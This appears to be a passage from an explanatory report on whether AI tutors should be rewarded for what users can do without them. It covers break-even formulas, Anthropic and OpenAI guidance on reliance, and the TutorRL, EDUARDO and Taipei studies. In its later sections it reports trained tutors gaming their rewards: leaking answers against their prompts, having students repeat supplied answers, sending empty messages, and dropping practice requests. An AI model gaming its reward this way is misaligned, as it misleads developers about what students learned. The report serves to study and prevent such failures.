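The argument from later learning is stronger, at least for children. Liu and colleagues say that pupils who never master fractions will struggle to learn algebra, though they concede that fractions might look like a job for a machine. If they are right, a child who lets AI do fractions could have trouble with algebra too. Liu and colleagues cite research in which difficulty with fractions predicted later difficulty in mathematics, but general ability or poor teaching could partly explain that link by affecting both. Their own experiments can't show whether relying on AI for fractions hinders later learning, because they tested adults within minutes and did not ask them to learn anything that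 builds on fractions.

Liu and colleagues also worry that the damage might be hard to reverse by the time anyone notices it. If so, developers should measure unassisted performance early, even while they are unsure how much it matters. Nobody has shown that such losses are hard to reverse, but a few tests without AI would be a small burden compared with discovering the losses years later.

Finally, people may value being able to do something themselves. A tool that completes crosswords is useless to someone who enjoys solving them. A man learning Portuguese to talk to his wife's parents may not be satisfied with an app that translates every sentence, even if the app never fails. But people differ in which abilities they care about. If someone is happy to have forgotten long division, a reward that counted the loss as harm would encourage preserving a skill she doesn't want.

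### Weighting the two measures by how often help is available

If both measures matter, an obvious compromise is to weight them by how often people will have AI. Let p be the probability that AI is available, A the assisted effect and U the unassisted effect. Then

average benefit = pA + (1 − p)U.

In Turkey, students with GPT Base scored 13.7 points above the control group in practice and 5.4 points below it in the exam, so

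average benefit = 13.7p − 5.4(1 − p).

This is zero when p = 5.4 ÷ (13.7 + 5.4), or about 0.28. By this calculation, GPT Base benefits any student who will have AI for more than 28% of future tasks. Most students with a phone would pass that threshold, so by this formula, the tutor seems worth giving them, even though it lowered exam scores.

The break-even point is imprecise even if the formula is right. The 95% interval for the exam loss is about 1.1 to 9.7 points, so the break-even point would range from 7% to 41% even if the practice gain were known exactly.

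The bigger problem is that the practice scores had little value apart from learning. The teachers already knew the answers to the problems they wrote. They set the problems to make students better at mathematics, and the exam measured that improvement. Adding the 13.7 points counts a correct practice answer as a benefit even when the student copied it and learned nothing. The sum makes more sense for customer support, where every problem an agent solves with the assistant helps a customer.

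The formula also doesn't separate having AI in the future from having practised with it in the past. A student who practises alone today can still use AI next year. The fair comparison is between two students who both have AI next year, one who practised with GPT Base and one who practised alone.

The simple model of an assisted score gives a rough idea of how they would compare. Suppose both later use a tool that solves 51% of problems, as GPT Base did, and solve what they can of the rest. If their exam scores represent their skill, then

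practised alone: 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.321 ≈ 66.7%

practised with GPT Base: 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.267 ≈ 64.1%.

The student who practised alone does better both with and without AI, so no value of p makes GPT Base the better way to practise. If both students accepted every answer from the tool, they would score the same with AI. GPT Base could be the better way to practise only if it taught students to use AI better, perhaps by asking clearer questions or spotting more mistakes. The Turkish students hardly changed how they used it over four sessions, but nobody tested this possibility directly by giving both groups a later exam with AI.

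Even if practice scores were valuable, the formula would have two other problems. It gives every task the same importance, although a student may have AI for homework but not for a university entrance exam. It also treats the loss of skill as fixed, although missing one topic can make the next harder to learn. The table shows how the break-even point changes under invented assumptions about task importance and skill loss.

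| Assumption | Break-even availability |
|---|---|
| Turkish estimates as they stand | 28% |
| Points lost without AI matter five times as much | 66% |
| The loss grows by 5.4 points with each of four topics | 50% |

In the last row, the losses are 5.4, 10.8, 16.2 and 21.6 points, an average of 13.5. The Turkish experiment did not test whether losses build up like this. They could also fade, for example if students caught up by revising. The break-even point would then be below 28%.

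As a reward, the formula would give skill very little weight whenever AI is nearly always available. At p = 0.95, a one-point gain with AI would outweigh an 18-point loss without it. The weight on skill could shrink further if a developer estimated p from how often people use the system, because users who could no longer work alone would use it more and raise p.

### Letting the user's goals decide

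An alternative is to ask what the task is for. A simple version is

benefit = a × effect on the task at hand + b × effect on later ability,

where a is how much the result matters to the user and b is how much the later ability matters. How often AI will be available still affects b, because a skill is worth less to someone who will rarely need it. But b also depends on what the person wants to learn, what other skills build on it and how serious a failure would be.

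For GPT Base, the total is positive only if a point on the practice sheet is worth more than about 0.4 of a point in the exam (5.4 ÷ 13.7). A school would probably say a practice point is worth almost nothing. A student might understandably disagree, since the practice counted towards his grade, but a grade for copied work no longer shows what he has learned.

An AI system cannot look up a and b, so it has to infer them from the request, ask the user, or follow a rule that someone else has set. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how they want their models to do this.

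Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to consider the user's immediate request, the deeper goal behind it and any unstated standards, and to respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life. It also wants Claude to care about the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

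Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in their interest. In separate work on how AI can disempower people, Anthropic lists reliance and dependency among the factors that can make the problem worse. It distinguishes a person who asks whether to send a message now from one who hands over all decisions.

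The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* starts from a different default, which is that models should assume users' long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. If a conversation seems to conflict with a user's broader goals, the model should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. In one example, a user who has previously said that he is saving for a home and needs a stable income asks for a resignation letter because he wants to quit his job the next day. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the model reminds him of what he said and suggests alternatives before drafting anything.

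The two defaults could lead to different answers to the same request for code. Anthropic's example allows for a user who doesn't want to learn, while OpenAI's assumption gives its model some reason to explain the code. The difference may be small in practice, because OpenAI calls this principle a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in its document. Context alone can override a guideline, so a user who is clearly in a hurry may just get the code.

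OpenAI is much firmer about personal relationships than about learning. Its models must not form any relationship with a user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones, and neither users nor developers can switch this rule off. OpenAI describes the section containing the rule as discouraging emotional reliance. The guidance on learning may be weaker because people reasonably disagree about which skills are worth keeping, whereas few would choose to lose the ability to have friends. OpenAI has updated the document since, most recently in August 2026, but has not mentioned any change to the guidance on learning in its summaries of the updates.

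These are statements of intent, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. The passages on reliance and learning also don't specify a test of whether users have kept their skills. A model could follow either document as well as it can and still make wrong predictions about what its users will be able to do next month.

### Homework and a spreadsheet formula

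Two requests show the difference a user's goals make. In the first, a ninth-grade student wants to know the dimensions of a rectangular garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres, a problem OpenAI uses as an example. If the width is w, then w(w + 3) = 40, so the garden is 5 metres by 8.

The teacher set the garden problem to teach students to turn a description into an equation, so a good measure of help would be whether this student can solve a different problem next week without help. A hint about how to write the area in terms of w might help him do that. Giving him the answer, "5 by 8", would raise his homework mark but probably do little else for him.

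The wording of the request is not enough to identify a case like this, because a landscape gardener could ask the same question about a real garden and need only the answer, 5 by 8. The student shouldn't always get a hint either. If he has solved ten similar problems and wants to check the eleventh, a plain answer takes away no practice. If he has been stuck for half an hour, he might learn more from a full worked solution than from another question about what he has tried.

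The second request comes from a shop owner who wants a spreadsheet formula that adds up her candle sales. The AI system gives her

=SUMIF(A2:A500,"candles",C2:C500)

The formula looks for "candles" in rows 2 to 500 of column A and adds the matching amounts in column C. The user wants to know whether to order more candles. She doesn't need to be able to write the formula from memory next week, so an unassisted test would be a poor measure of how well the system helped her.

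A correct total today is not quite enough either, because when her list of sales reaches row 501, the formula will leave out the new sales without warning, and she may order too few candles. A better reply would use the whole column or explain the row numbers in a sentence. A reward for assisted performance should therefore depend on whether her totals are still right a few months later, as well as whether she was pleased with the formula when she got it.

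If she mentions that she is taking a bookkeeping course, the help should change because her goals have changed. The system could also combine the two kinds of help by giving her the formula for the shop, since she needs the total now, and then letting her try to write the one for soap herself.

### Who decides when wishes and interests differ?

The student might say that he understands the benefits of practice but wants the answer anyway. If he is an adult, he has a strong claim to decide, because he knows how tired he is, what else he has to do and how much he cares about algebra, while the AI system has very little of this information. Under OpenAI's guideline, a general chatbot could mention the drawback once and then solve the problem.

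People's endorsement of their own reliance on AI is weak evidence of benefit when they lack good information. The Turkish students with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, so asking them whether they endorsed their reliance would not have revealed the harm. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who never work without AI do not find out what they are capable of. To decide well, people would need an occasional test without AI, and probably some idea of how similar people do when they practise without it.

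People can sometimes see the problem themselves. In the chess experiment, many of the students who could ask for help said they would prefer to train without tips in future. A user could make such a choice in advance by telling the system on Sunday not to give him answers. On Thursday evening, with homework due, he may ask for one anyway. His present wish then conflicts with his considered goal, and both are on record.

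OpenAI's general rule favours the user's Thursday instruction over his Sunday one, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one that contradicts it. This is sensible when someone changes his mind about a document's font, but it makes it hard for him to commit himself in advance. A study mode could keep Sunday's instruction in force until the end of the week, or at least make him wait ten minutes before cancelling it. Since he chose the restriction himself, this would be less paternalistic than a company deciding that he ought to practise.

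When the user is a child, schools and parents have a better claim to decide. Anthropic requires users of its own chat service to be over 18 and tells Claude to treat users as adults unless there are signs otherwise. Its respect for user autonomy is therefore a poor guide to a ninth-grader's homework. Anthropic and OpenAI both let a business or school that builds on their models restrict what the models will do. In OpenAI's version of the garden problem, the developer has told the model to give hints rather than solutions. When the student tells the model to ignore this and solve the problem, OpenAI wants it to keep guiding him.

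That rule works only while the student stays in the tutoring program, and he can get the solution from an ordinary chatbot in another tab. OpenAI gives developers broad freedom to set restrictions partly because it expects those with overly restrictive products to lose customers. Competition may well remove pointless restrictions, but a tutor that withholds answers could also lose customers, even if its students learn more.

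AI developers have the weakest claim to decide which skills a person should keep, because they know little about each user's life and may earn more when people rely on their products. But unlike users, they can test thousands of people with and without the system. Publishing the results would help users decide for themselves, though developers would have to look for losses of skill that they might prefer not to find.

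Sometimes users should not make this decision alone, because other people bear the consequences. A doctor might be content to let software find polyps and search less carefully herself, but her patients would have reason to object if the software failed during their examination. A hospital could therefore require her to keep practising without it.

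## Can an AI system be trained to improve what users do without it?

Researchers have trained AI systems to do this in simulation, with modest gains. At ETH Zurich, they rewarded AI tutors when a language model playing the student solved a new problem with the tutor's messages hidden. The tutors got better at this, but the researchers did not test them with human students. In Taipei, an algorithm that chose practice problems for high school students raised their scores on an exam taken without AI. Its reward was based on how well each problem's difficulty suited the student, not on the student's exam score.

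### Training with a simulated student

Reinforcement learning is the name for training a system with rewards. To train a tutor this way, a developer repeats three steps many times:

1. The tutor holds several separate conversations with a simulated student about the same problem.
2. After each conversation the simulated student takes a test, and a program turns the result into a reward.
3. The training procedure compares the conversations and adjusts the tutor so that messages like those in the better ones become more likely.

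Suppose four conversations earn 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The average is 0.4, so the procedure reinforces the last one and discourages the others. If all four had earned 0.4, the procedure would change nothing, even if the tutor had given away the answer in two of them.

Both projects in Zurich used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model that often gets school mathematics wrong, as the simulated student. Training changed only the tutor, so a conversation could affect the student's test answers only through its text, which the student could reread during the test. What the test measured therefore depended on how much of that text the researchers let the student see.

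### A test with the tutor's words in view

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, later known as TutorRL, that used 10,000 mathematics problems the student model could solve by itself between 1% and 60% of the time. After a conversation of up to 16 turns with the tutor, the student tried the same problem again with the whole conversation visible. The tutor had stopped replying, but the student could still read its explanation, so the score is close to a measure of assisted performance.

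The easiest way to raise such a score is to tell the student the answer. To discourage this, the researchers had another language model judge whether the tutor had leaked the solution and whether it had been helpful. The reward was

reward = solve rate + λ × (accepted − 1).

The solve rate is the share of the student's final answers that are correct. "Accepted" is 1 if every judgement is favourable and 0 otherwise, so a rejected conversation loses λ, a penalty the researchers set in advance.

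For example, suppose a student solves the problem 90% of the time after hearing the answer and 60% of the time after a few hints. If λ is 0, the reward is 0.9 for telling and 0.6 for hinting. If λ is 0.75, the reward for telling drops to 0.15, while the reward for hinting stays at 0.6. With these success rates, hinting has the higher reward whenever λ is above 0.3.

The table shows how tutors trained with different penalties did on 500 problems that they had not seen in training.

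| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty for giving away the answer, training tripled how often tutors did so. Tutors trained with a low penalty often stated the solution or left only a trivial step such as "2+3=?", even when prompted not to. A developer who judged the tutors only by the student's solve rate would have chosen the one that gave away the answer in nine out of ten conversations.

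After training with a penalty of 0.75, the tutor leaked less than before and raised the solve rate by more than twice as much. But a higher penalty did not always reduce leaking, since the tutor trained with a penalty of 1.0 leaked more than the one trained with 0.75. A developer has to find a good penalty by trial and error because the two parts of the reward conflict.

None of these figures measures whether the student could solve a different problem. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that properly measuring learning would mean testing students later to see whether they can transfer what they learned.

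### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues changed the test. Their method, EDUARDO, measures something closer to unassisted performance, in five steps:

1. Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites a problem with new numbers or a new story but keeps the method of solution. It then solves its own version from scratch, and the researchers keep the problem only if the answers match.
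2. The simulated student tries the new problem 16 times before any tutoring.
3. The tutor and student discuss the original problem.
4. A program replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)", so that only the student's own messages remain.
5. The student tries the new problem 16 more times, with those messages as its notes.

If the student does better the second time, the program calculates the learning gain as

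learning gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before).

The division turns the improvement into a share of the improvement that was possible. If the student does not improve, the gain is the score after minus the score before, with no division.

In one pair from the test set, the tutored problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. The new problem asks the same about 34,034, and the answer is 50. The student solved the new problem in 3 of its 16 attempts before tutoring, a score of 0.1875. Suppose it solves 8 of 16 afterwards, a score of 0.5. Then

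learning gain = (0.5 − 0.1875) ÷ (1 − 0.1875) ≈ 0.38.

In other words, 13 of the 16 attempts failed at first, and the tutoring fixed the equivalent of 5 of them.

The tutor gets credit for this gain only if the conversation passes two checks, called gates. A judge model votes three times on each, and the majority decides.

The no-handover gate rejects a conversation if the tutor states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or sets out so much of the solution that only arithmetic is left. These rules also apply to hints phrased as questions, so asking "what do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor out x.

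The correctness gate rejects a conversation if the tutor makes a mathematical mistake, treats a correct step as wrong, or leaves a student's error uncorrected at the end. It also rejects conversations with some kinds of bad behaviour, such as unfinished replies.

A conversation that fails either gate scores −0.2, however much the student improved. In the example, the tutor would get 0.38 for a conversation that passed and −0.2 for one in which it gave away the factors. A conversation that passed but taught nothing would score 0, which is still better than giving away the answer. Positive gains also count for less when the tutor's messages are too long. If every message were twice the budget of 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), the gain would count for half.

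The gates don't require the careful balancing that TutorRL's penalty does, because telling the student the answer no longer raises the test score much. Macina and colleagues used the same settings for tutors of four sizes, from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

The largest tutor's average gain rose from 0.22 before training to 0.29 after. The smallest improved more, from 0.10 to 0.25, but before training 70% of its messages to the student were empty because it used up its length limit on hidden reasoning. Some of its improvement probably came from learning to reply at all. The middle two improved by only 0.02 and 0.03.

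The researchers also ran a TutorRL tutor through the new test. It produced a gain of 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the model it was trained from. TutorRL's training, in which the student could see the tutor's words, apparently did not improve the student's performance on a new problem without them. This is the most direct comparison of the two rewards, though the tutor was given an unfamiliar prompt. The two projects also used different judges. The untrained model leaked the solution in 29% of conversations by TutorRL's standard and 93% by EDUARDO's, so their leak rates are not comparable.

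### Removing one part at a time

In an ablation to find out what each part of EDUARDO contributes, Macina and colleagues retrained the smallest tutor three times, leaving out a different part each time. One version had no gates, one left the tutor's words visible during the test, and one tested the student on the original problem instead of a new one.

| Version | Gain on new problem | Gain on same problem | Answer handover | Teaching score (1 to 5) | Preferred to human teacher, MathDial | Preferred to human teacher, Eedi |
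|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training* | 0.10 | 0.11 | 17% | 2.26 | 30% | 39% |
| Full method | 0.25 | 0.37 | 31% | 3.66 | 78% | 72% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 0.38 | 61% | 2.80 | 65% | 74% |
| Tutor's words visible* | 0.24 | 0.39 | 13% | 3.18 | 65% | 59% |
| Original problem in the test | 0.23 | 0.40 | 47% | 2.72 | 56% | 65% |

A judge model assigns the teaching score. For the last two columns, the researchers cut off real tutoring conversations in the middle, each tutor wrote the next message, and a scoring model compared it with the human teacher's. Asterisks mark versions that sent many empty messages or ran out of space before the conversation ended. An empty message can't reveal anything, so these versions' handover rates are too low.

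All four trained versions produced almost the same gain on the new problem, although they taught very differently. The learning gain alone would have given no reason to prefer the full method to a version that gave away the answer twice as often.

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, even though its prompt told it never to state the final answer first. Hiding the tutor's words was supposed to make this pointless, but a simulated student that receives a solution tends to write some of it in its next message, which stays in its notes. Macina and colleagues found that the student's gain levelled off at about 0.24 whether the student had worked out the answer or copied it. Conversations with and without a handover earned similar rewards, so training did little to favour either kind, and the tutor kept handing over solutions.

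The gates changed that by penalizing every detected handover by at least 0.2. They also seem to have made the tutor more accurate, since a judge rated its factual correctness 4.19 out of 5 with them and 3.43 without. But the full method still gave away the solution in 31% of conversations at this size. The largest tutor did so in 9%, the same as before training.

Testing the student on the original problem raised answer handover to 47%, even with the gates in place. This is probably because a copied answer is very useful when the test repeats the question, so the tutor again benefited from giving it away. This version also did worst in the comparison with the human teachers in MathDial, a collection of mathematics tutoring conversations.

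The effect of hiding the tutor's words is harder to judge. The version with visible words did worse against human teachers in both collections, but 27% of its messages were empty and 40% of its conversations were cut short. In MathDial, it also used about three and a half times as much hidden reasoning per message as the full method. Macina and colleagues suggest that a tutor has less reason to work out the solution itself when only the student's writing counts, but note that the length problems could also explain the difference.

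The researchers trained each version only once and at one size, so another training run might shift these numbers by several points. Removing a part of the method did not make every measure worse, since the Eedi result was 74% without the gates and 72% with the full method. The clearest result is the rise in handover from 31% to 61%.

### Why the tutor stopped setting independent work

Good teachers reduce their help as a student improves, which educators call fading. They might explain one problem, give a hint on the next, and then ask the student to do a third alone. In tests of the largest tutor, the share of its messages asking the student to work independently fell to 0% after training.

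Each training conversation covered one problem and ended with a test. Asking the student to practise would use up one of the tutor's turns, and any benefit on later problems would come after the reward was calculated. Training therefore removed the tutor's habit of asking students to practise, which may be essential for making them independent, even though the reward was meant to measure what they could do alone.

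Other habits changed in more encouraging ways. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of the tutor's teaching moves, and supplied answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests for students to justify what they had said rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. The gates directly discouraged explaining and supplying answers, but no part of the reward concerned justification. The tutor probably asked for it more often because a student who explains a step leaves better notes for the test.

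A longer training episode might restore fading. The tutor could help with five related problems and receive its reward only after the user is tested on a sixth. But the training algorithm would have to identify which of perhaps a hundred messages had affected the test result, and each reward would take much longer to produce.

### Choosing practice problems in Taipei

Buçinca and colleagues made an early attempt at training with people in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They trained systems to choose what support to give people making decisions, aiming to improve either the accuracy of the decisions or what people learned about the subject. Offline reinforcement learning uses records of past interactions, so the systems didn't have to experiment on new people during training. The systems consistently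 improved accuracy, but they improved learning only in particular cases.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, studied high school students learning Python. They used reinforcement learning to choose each student's next problem instead of changing the chatbot. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, had also worked on the Turkish experiment, in which GPT Tutor helped students only when they asked and did not improve their exam scores.

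The course ran for about five months in 2025 at ten schools. Students watched recorded lectures and typically had to solve 15 practice problems in each of ten modules. All had the same chatbot, based on GPT-4o and prompted not to give direct answers. The study randomly assigned students to receive problems either in a fixed order from easy to hard or in an order that adapted to them. Everyone then took a paper exam without digital devices.

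The algorithm estimated how many serious attempts a student would need to solve a standard problem. Students often resubmit their code after fixing a typing error, so a language model read the successive versions and counted only those that changed the program meaningfully. The algorithm also predicted how quickly each student would improve, partly from the quality of their earlier conversations with the chatbot.

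It then compared the student's present position with where they had started and where they were likely to end up:

remaining effort = (attempts needed now − attempts needed eventually) ÷ (attempts needed at the start − attempts needed eventually).

Suppose a student needed 5 attempts at the start, needs 3 now, and will eventually need 1. The remaining effort is (3 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5. The researchers had decided that a student with a remaining effort between 0.4 and 0.6 should get a medium problem, the second of four levels. The algorithm would earn a reward of 1 for choosing medium, 0.75 for hard, and 0.5 for very hard. Before each choice, it simulated the next ten problems many times and picked the level that led to the highest total reward.

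This reward is based on the researchers' belief that people learn most from problems slightly harder than those they find easy. It does not include a test of unassisted performance. The researchers used the exam to check whether applying that belief led to better results.

Students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam, or about 35.5 marks compared with 31.8. The 95% interval runs from just above zero to about 0.3. According to Chung and colleagues, beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing, although this difference could be due to chance.

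The result depends somewhat on which students are included. Of the 1,047 who enrolled, the main analysis includes 770. The researchers excluded 94 who did not take the exam and 29 whom they suspected of cheating, as they had planned in advance. They also excluded 154 final-year students, who took a faster course and did not get the adaptive order until a month after they started. That is a sensible reason to exclude them, but including them reduces the gain to about 0.11, which is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

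The trial shows that one way of practising with AI was better than another. Every student had the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either group learned more than they would have with a textbook and a teacher. The 0.15 is a difference between two unassisted scores, not an unassisted effect as defined earlier.

Extra practice time may explain the gain. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but according to The Hechinger Report, students with the adaptive order spent about three minutes longer on each, or roughly an hour per module instead of half an hour or less. Chung and colleagues estimate that the extra time and attempts account for nearly all of the improvement. Students chose how long to work, so this estimate is not firm evidence that the extra practice caused the improvement. Even if the estimate is right, getting teenagers to spend twice as long on programming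 exercises is an achievement.

The chatbot's teaching style seems to have mattered less. The researchers also randomly assigned students to one of three versions of its prompt, which encouraged discovery, structured repetition, or acting like a study partner, and found no clear difference in exam scores. Yet students with the adaptive order asked the same chatbot better questions, according to a language model that rated the conversations. Perhaps problems of the right difficulty gave them something worth asking about.

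The students had volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications, so less motivated students might not respond the same way. The researchers equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, but Angel Chung, who led the work, told The Hechinger Report that this conversion was "not a perfect estimate". That would be a surprisingly large gain from a five-month optional course.

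### How a reward for unassisted performance can fail

A tutor can raise test scores by preparing students for the test and little else. The test problem about 34,034 overlaps with the tutored problem about 85,085, because 34,034 is 2 × 17,017 and 85,085 is 5 × 17,017. A student whose notes contain the factors of 17,017 already has most of the answer. Macina and colleagues checked that the final answers differed, but a student could still reuse a step that it copied.

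In the tutored problem of another pair, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student has to find m² − 2m + 1. Since m² − 2m = 7, the answer is 8. The new problem has the same form with different numbers, so a student could solve both by changing the sign of the equation's last number and adding the last number in the question, without knowing why this works. Asked for 2m² − 4m + 1 with the first equation, that student would say 8 again, but the answer is 15. Tests that mix close variants with problems that need some adaptation would make such shortcuts less rewarding.

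While developing EDUARDO, the researchers saw the tutor exploit the reward in other ways. Sometimes it told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so that the answer remained in the student's messages when the program hid the tutor's. At other times it wrote messages with no content and was rewarded for what the student worked out alone. The correctness gate now rejects conversations in which the tutor asks the student to repeat supplied material or never engages with the problem.

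The second trick works because EDUARDO compares the student with its own earlier score. A control group that practised alone would show how much of the gain comes from the tutor. Students still gained 0.13 to 0.14 with tutors that gave away the answer in 83% to 93% of conversations, and Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. Subtracting what the student would have gained alone might not change the training much, since the procedure compares conversations about the same problem, but it would better show whether the tutor is worth having.

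A tutor could also improve its results by influencing who takes the test or what their starting scores are. If the starting score came from a test during the conversation, a tutor could confuse the student first and then get credit for clearing up the confusion. EDUARDO avoids this by measuring the starting score before the tutor says anything. With human users, a tutor could raise its average by annoying weaker students until they leave.

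Withholding too much help can also leave a student stuck. LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a teaching model from Google, leaked the solution in 0.9% of conversations in the TutorRL tests, but it raised the student's solve rate by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may avoid leaks too strictly to help students who need direct guidance. EDUARDO's prompt allows the tutor to demonstrate an idea on a different example if a student has genuinely tried and made no progress. A general assistant would need a broader exception for users who only want a result.

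Some useful help may also have no effect on the next test. After training, encouraging remarks still made up only 2% of the largest EDUARDO tutor's teaching moves, because its reward gave no credit for them. Unlike a simulated student, a discouraged twelve-year-old may give up, and the reward would have to cover several weeks to reflect that.

Measuring human learning over several weeks is slow and expensive. The Taipei trial took five months to produce 770 usable exam scores. A typical EDUARDO training run, which uses a simulated student, includes 25,600 conversations and about 410,000 test attempts, and takes 10 to 12 hours. With human students and half-hour sessions, the same number of conversations would take 12,800 hours of their time, plus a week's wait before testing. Each reward would also be much noisier, because a person could take a given test only once, while the simulated student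 takes it 16 times.

Developers will therefore probably keep training on a quick measure and use human tests to check the result, as Chung and colleagues did. This works only as long as the quick measure tracks the human result. In simulation, the adaptive algorithm earned 94% of the maximum reward, compared with 58% for a fixed order. The difference in the real exam was much smaller.

Simulated students may be the weakest part of this approach. The one in EDUARDO makes genuine mistakes, but it does not get tired, forget over the weekend, or start relying on a chatbot for homework. Most importantly, it did about as well after copying a solution as after working one out, whereas exam scores suggest that the students who used GPT Base in Turkey learned less when they copied. Developers therefore cannot use a simulated student like this to detect learning lost to copying. That may be why EDUARDO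 needed a separate rule against handing over solutions. A reward based on human students might discourage this without a separate rule.

A system trained in a simulation can also learn to do something that would be bad for people. As a comparison, Chung and colleagues trained a neural network on their simulated Python students with the same reward as their own algorithm. It learned to always give everyone the hardest problems. In the simulation, harder problems always make students learn faster, and nobody gives up. The researchers added a penalty for assigning hard problems too early and did not use this network with the students in Taipei.
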